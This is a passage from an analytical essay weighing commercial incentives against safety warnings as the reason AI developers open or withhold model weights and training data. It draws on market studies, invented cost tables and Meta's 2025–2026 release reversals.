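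Researchers can't tell from the weights alone what a developer removed from the training data. If a company says it filtered out dangerous biology and the model then fails a biology test, the filtering may have worked, or the testers may have prompted the model poorly. With the data, researchers could search for the dangerous documents directly and judge how much an attacker would have to add back.

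Missing data can also make a model look safer than it is. Imagine a test with 100 harmful requests, 30 of which were in the model's training examples together with the correct refusals. The model refuses all 30, and it refuses half of the other 70:

30 + (0.5 × 70) = 65 refusals

The developer reports a refusal rate of 65%, but the rate is only 50% for requests the model hasn't seen before. Outsiders could correct the figure if they knew how much the model's training data overlapped with the test, but none of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied adequately disclosed this overlap. Overlap can also inflate ability scores, which would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

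This secrecy weakens the evidence on both sides, because a company that calls its open model safe and a company that calls a competitor's open model dangerous may both rely on tests that nobody else can repeat. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Anthropic and OpenAI reported more about risk than most companies, but readers still could not check much of it.

Publishing everything would create other problems. Attackers could use a collection of requests that defeated a model's safeguards, and they could use a list of the biology papers a developer removed from its training data to decide what to read. Public test questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which makes the tests less reliable. Developers could avoid most of these problems by publishing their methods, full results and any known overlap between test questions and training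 data, while showing the dangerous material only to independent testers. Both open and closed developers could do this without changing their decision about releasing the weights.

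## Why companies open some models and close others

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away something it could have sold, but a free model can help some companies earn money in other ways. If these commercial incentives explain most of what developers publish and withhold, Eiras and colleagues were probably wrong to call warnings about danger one of the main causes of the skew.

### Adding up the gains and losses

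A company gains by opening a model if:

added profit from related products + value of wide adoption > lost access sales + expected safety and legal costs

Related products include chips, cloud services and advertising. Wide adoption can make a company better known and help it improve its next model. Lost access sales are the profit the company would have made by charging for use of the model. Safety and legal costs are those the company itself would bear, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation, each multiplied by its probability.

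Here are invented figures for three companies, in millions of dollars:

| Invented example | Chip maker | Seller of model access | Late entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added profit from related products | 800 | 100 | 50 |
| Value of wide adoption | 200 | 300 | 250 |
| Lost access sales | 100 | 3,000 | 50 |
| Expected safety and legal costs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Net gain from opening | 800 | −2,700 | 150 |

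A chip maker gains from releasing a free model because anyone who runs it needs chips. A company that sells access to its model would give up its main income by releasing it for free. A late entrant has few customers to lose and needs people to try its model.

Warnings could change these decisions by raising the expected safety and legal costs of publishing, especially for companies whose decision is close. Another $150 million in expected costs would wipe out the late entrant's gain, but the chip maker would still publish its model, and the seller would keep its model closed either way.

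A company's calculation about whether to open a model leaves out any harm to the public that the company doesn't pay for. It can profit from publishing a dangerous model or lose money by publishing a harmless one, so its decision is poor evidence of whether the release is safe.

### How long access sales last

The seller's $3 billion loss assumes that it earns $500 million a month from access and would stay ahead of the best open model for six months. Once an open model matches the seller's, many companies can offer it and compete on price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies this market using data from the marketplace OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. Open models cost about 90%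 less than closed models of similar ability.

The seller therefore has less to lose as its lead shrinks:

| Lead over the best open model | Lost access sales ($ millions) | Net gain from opening ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3,000 | −2,700 |
| 2 months | 1,000 | −700 |
| 18 days | 300 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 300 |

In the essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". In this example, it is worth $1 billion.

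But customers don't switch as quickly as the table assumes. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared prices, test scores and use on OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market. Closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue. They cost six times as much on average, although open models usually caught up with them within three to six months. Many customers paid for a closed model when a cheaper open one scored higher. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving these customers to the better open models would cut average prices by more than 70% and save $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

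That estimate depends on scaling up from a small marketplace, and other assumptions about the market's size gave figures from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. It also accounts for only price and test scores, while customers may have good reasons to pay more, such as the cost of switching or distrust of a foreign model. Nagle also works with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. But Demirer and colleagues, three of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, also found that open models consistently made up less than 30% of token use. In any given month, more than half of the firms they studied used only one model.

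Such loyalty gives companies a reason to keep a model closed even after open models catch up. If loyal customers would still pay a company $100 million a month for ten months, opening the model would cost the company $1 billion in sales, for a net loss of $700 million.

Customers have become much more willing to use open models since 2025, at least on OpenRouter. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that open models produced 69.1% of the tokens in a later snapshot. But closed developers still earn most of the revenue if Mozilla is right that open models account for only 4% of it.

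*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines how markets reacted to 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025. The results for technology shares were too noisy to show whether investors sell shares in closed developers when a good open model comes out. The bond results were clearer. In the six weeks around a release, the yield on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points for open ones. Open models may have raised yields by letting more kinds of business invest in AI, which increases borrowing. But investors could also have expected faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe, or reacted to other news, so the result doesn't help much with the safety dispute.

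### Which models companies open

If companies worry about losing sales, they should be less willing to open a model that is far ahead of its open competitors. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found this pattern in data on major releases. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a model for every 10 points by which it beat the best open model on a 100-point test.

This result doesn't separate commercial motives from fear of misuse, because a model far ahead of open competitors would earn the most from access and also add the most risk if published. A more useful result from Habibi is that big technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers, after allowing for differences such as quality. This gap is easier to explain by related products than by danger, because a big company can use a better model in many products, whereas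 a model is equally dangerous whoever publishes it. Habibi also found that research activity increased after Meta released LLaMA, which suggests that outsiders help develop the technology a company has opened.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate how much that help is worth. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, scored each on six aspects of openness, and counted the developers who built on it each month. They found that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, and they attribute the rest to what companies learn from those developers. Having a hundred more developers was associated with a score about 0.05 higher for the company's next model; the median score was 0.17.

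That would be a big improvement, but the statistical evidence for it is weak, and popular developers may have had more money to spend on their next model. The method also assumes that companies choose how open to be in order to maximise profit, so a company that published its weights on principle would appear to expect large profits later.

Jamison and Yu also found that greater openness attracted developers to weak models but made less difference as models improved, and seemed to deter them from using the strongest. They suggest that most developers don't have the hardware to run the strongest models themselves. If so, opening a top model costs a company more in lost sales and brings it fewer new users than opening a weaker one.

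### Meta's reversals

When Meta opened its Llama models, it had little revenue to lose from selling access to them. In 2023 remarks that Habibi quotes, Zuckerberg said he didn't expect "a large amount of revenue in the near term" from LLaMA. He also said he wanted to build generative AI into every Meta product. Meta wrote in 2024 that selling access to models "isn't our business model".

Critics panned Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to run a new laboratory. That July, Zuckerberg signalled that Meta would not open all its most advanced models, citing new safety concerns (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*).

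The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without downloadable weights. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the model came close to the best closed models on many tests. Meta used Muse Spark in its own products, offered selected partners a private preview and said it hoped to open later versions.

Both safety and money could explain why Meta didn't release Muse Spark's weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risks were acceptable for release in the Meta AI app, partly because of safeguards around the model. That conclusion didn't cover a downloadable copy, which would lack those safeguards. Meta also finally had a model it could hope to charge for.

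On 10 August 2026, Meta changed direction again by publishing Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the model's Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on the Llama licences. Axios reported that Meta would also open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks".

Meta kept this promise on 15 October, 66 days later. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the model, which Meta calls Muse Spark Open, is the one Meta had promised. Meta gave the model more safety training because its weights were being published, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta also put commercial conditions in the licence, which it hadn't done for Muse Glimmer. This makes sense if Meta stood to lose more sales of access by opening the larger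 model.

Competition explains why Meta reopened its models better than warnings about risk do. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, points out that Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that openness could set Meta apart from them and win political support. Meta also changed course despite new warnings. Between its closed launch in April and its August promise to reopen its models, Anthropic warned about Mythos, the Five Eyes agencies told organisations to prepare for attacks, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

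Meta could also afford to give Muse Spark 1.2 away. Its advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Zuckerberg also plans to earn money from Muse, a personal agent, through subscriptions and a small cut of users' transactions, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. In the same interview he said that "it's not that everything we do is open source either" and that Meta would soon release a much more advanced model, so Muse Spark 1.2 may have been losing its commercial value when Meta released it.

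Zuckerberg may also sincerely believe that openness makes AI safer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, called him "annoyingly out of touch" but agreed with him that open-source AI is important.

### Alibaba, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Chinese start-ups

Alibaba has released the weights of most of its Qwen models, but in November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without them, Bloomberg reported. Jamison and Yu note that Alibaba sells access to Qwen models through its cloud service. Free models can attract developers to that service, where some will pay for the strongest model. Beijing's draft export rules, published a month before the launch, could also have made Alibaba cautious.

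OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models, so it would lose a lot by opening its best one. It released the open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025, the same week as GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Customers who wanted OpenAI's best model still had to pay for it, while the company could offer gpt-oss to people who wanted to run a model themselves. Altman had postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests, so fear of misuse delayed the release but didn't prevent it.

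Nvidia sells chips, so its gain from free models depends on how much extra computing they create. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value in one day, partly because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% price cut increases use by slightly more than 1%. They compared companies offering the same model, so some of the increase probably came from customers switching between those companies. Cheap open models may therefore not increase total demand for chips by much in the short run.

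Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot resemble the late entrant. A foreign company may refuse to send private data to a server in China but be willing to run the model's weights on its own machines. By publishing the weights, the start-up loses few sales of paid access to foreign customers, and it can gain users who would never have opened an account. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes this use of openness as a way to enter markets where customers care about price.

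Moonshot's licence also shows how a company can open a model and still keep some of the sales of access to it. The large companies that need an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to Kimi K3 are also the most likely to take Moonshot's customers.

### How distillation changes the calculation

Distillation can reduce what a company gains by keeping its weights private. Suppose competitors train on a closed model's answers and catch up in three months instead of six. In the invented example, opening the weights would then cost the seller $1.5 billion in lost access sales instead of $3 billion. The seller would still keep the model closed, but it would have only half as long to earn back what it spent on training.

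Distillation also makes it cheaper for late entrants to build a model worth publishing, so more companies have to decide whether to open one. This could increase the number of open models even though distillation doesn't make publishing a finished model more profitable.

Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for others to distil the model, meaning to train their own on its answers, because the company can no longer limit how many answers they collect or ban their accounts. This is a serious drawback for a leading developer but a minor one for a company whose model has few abilities worth copying.

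A company can also distil its own model. Nolan reports that Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark while Muse Spark was still closed. A developer can therefore give away a useful small model and keep selling the large one.

Companies' views on distillation tend to follow these interests. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg, whose company has been trying to catch up with them, defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". The same principle would let competitors train on Meta's models, but for now Meta probably has more to gain from it than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

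### Whether warnings cause the skew

If warnings explain why releases are uneven, developers should publish fewer models after prominent warnings, cite danger as their reason, and withhold mainly what could help someone cause harm. If commercial incentives explain it, developers should close models they can sell, and open models when they fall behind competitors or can earn money in other ways. They should also withhold harmless material that would help competitors or expose them to lawsuits.

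| | Expected if warnings are the main cause | Expected if commercial incentives are the main cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | Closed | Closed | Mostly closed |
| Releases after the alarms of April to July 2026 | Fewer open models | Depends on competition | Several major open releases |
| Models of equal quality | Similar choices by all companies | More openness from companies with related products | Big technology companies opened more |
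| Training data | Mostly published | Withheld | Mostly withheld, even by open developers |
| Precautions before open releases | More | Few, unless they pay | More from some developers |

Either safety or commercial interest could explain why companies close their strongest models, because these models are usually both the most dangerous and the most valuable. Both could also explain why OpenAI became more secretive after GPT-2. The company had warned about misuse, but Björkegren notes that observers also saw the change coincide with models becoming economically useful.

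The timing of releases in 2026 is harder to explain by warnings. In the five months after the Hugging Face break-in, Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon all published the weights of major models. So many releases after so much alarm would be surprising if warnings were a main cause of closure, though the warnings may still have prevented some others.

Companies' stated reasons for keeping a model closed are weaker evidence of their motives, because citing safety makes them look better than citing profit. An admission that goes against a company's image is more believable. In 2023, for example, an OpenAI leader said that competition was a stronger reason than safety for staying closed.

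Developers' secrecy about training data is the best evidence against the idea that the dangers they warn about explain what they withhold. Warnings about open models are mainly about weights, and most training data is ordinary text and code. Safety concerns could justify hiding a list of filtered biology papers, but they can't explain why so many developers publish their weights and withhold nearly all the data.

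Copyright is a more likely reason to keep training data private. Authors and publishers could learn from a published dataset that a company used their work. If publishing the data raised the company's chance of a settlement as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion by ten percentage points, its expected cost would rise by $150 million. That would cancel the late entrant's gain in the example, so a company might publish its weights but keep its data private.

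Trade secrecy is another likely reason. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that greater openness makes a company's AI model easier for customers to adapt but can also make competing models easier to use. A company may therefore do best by opening its model only partly. According to the paper, a law requiring full openness could lead the company to charge more, and customers might then adapt the model less than before.

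Ai2 and the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University published much more of their data than most companies. They heard the same warnings as those companies, but neither depends on selling access to its models. Their models are also weaker than the best commercial ones, so they had less reason to worry about misuse.

Warnings have affected how developers prepare open models more than whether they release them. Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai all took extra precautions with their open models in 2026 and then published the weights. No company in these cases cancelled an open release because another company had warned against it, so the cases do not support Eiras and colleagues' claim.

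Some effects of warnings would be hard to see. A small laboratory might abandon a model without announcing it, or a lawyer might advise a company to keep its weights private because a new safety law seems likely. Interviews with developers who dropped plans for an open release could reveal such cases.

Commercial incentives may also produce both the warnings and the closed models. Habibi's analysis suggests that a company far ahead of its open competitors may gain by slowing them down. Such a company would keep its own weights private to protect its sales and might also warn about open models. Warnings and closed models would then appear together even if the warnings had not discouraged anyone from releasing weights.
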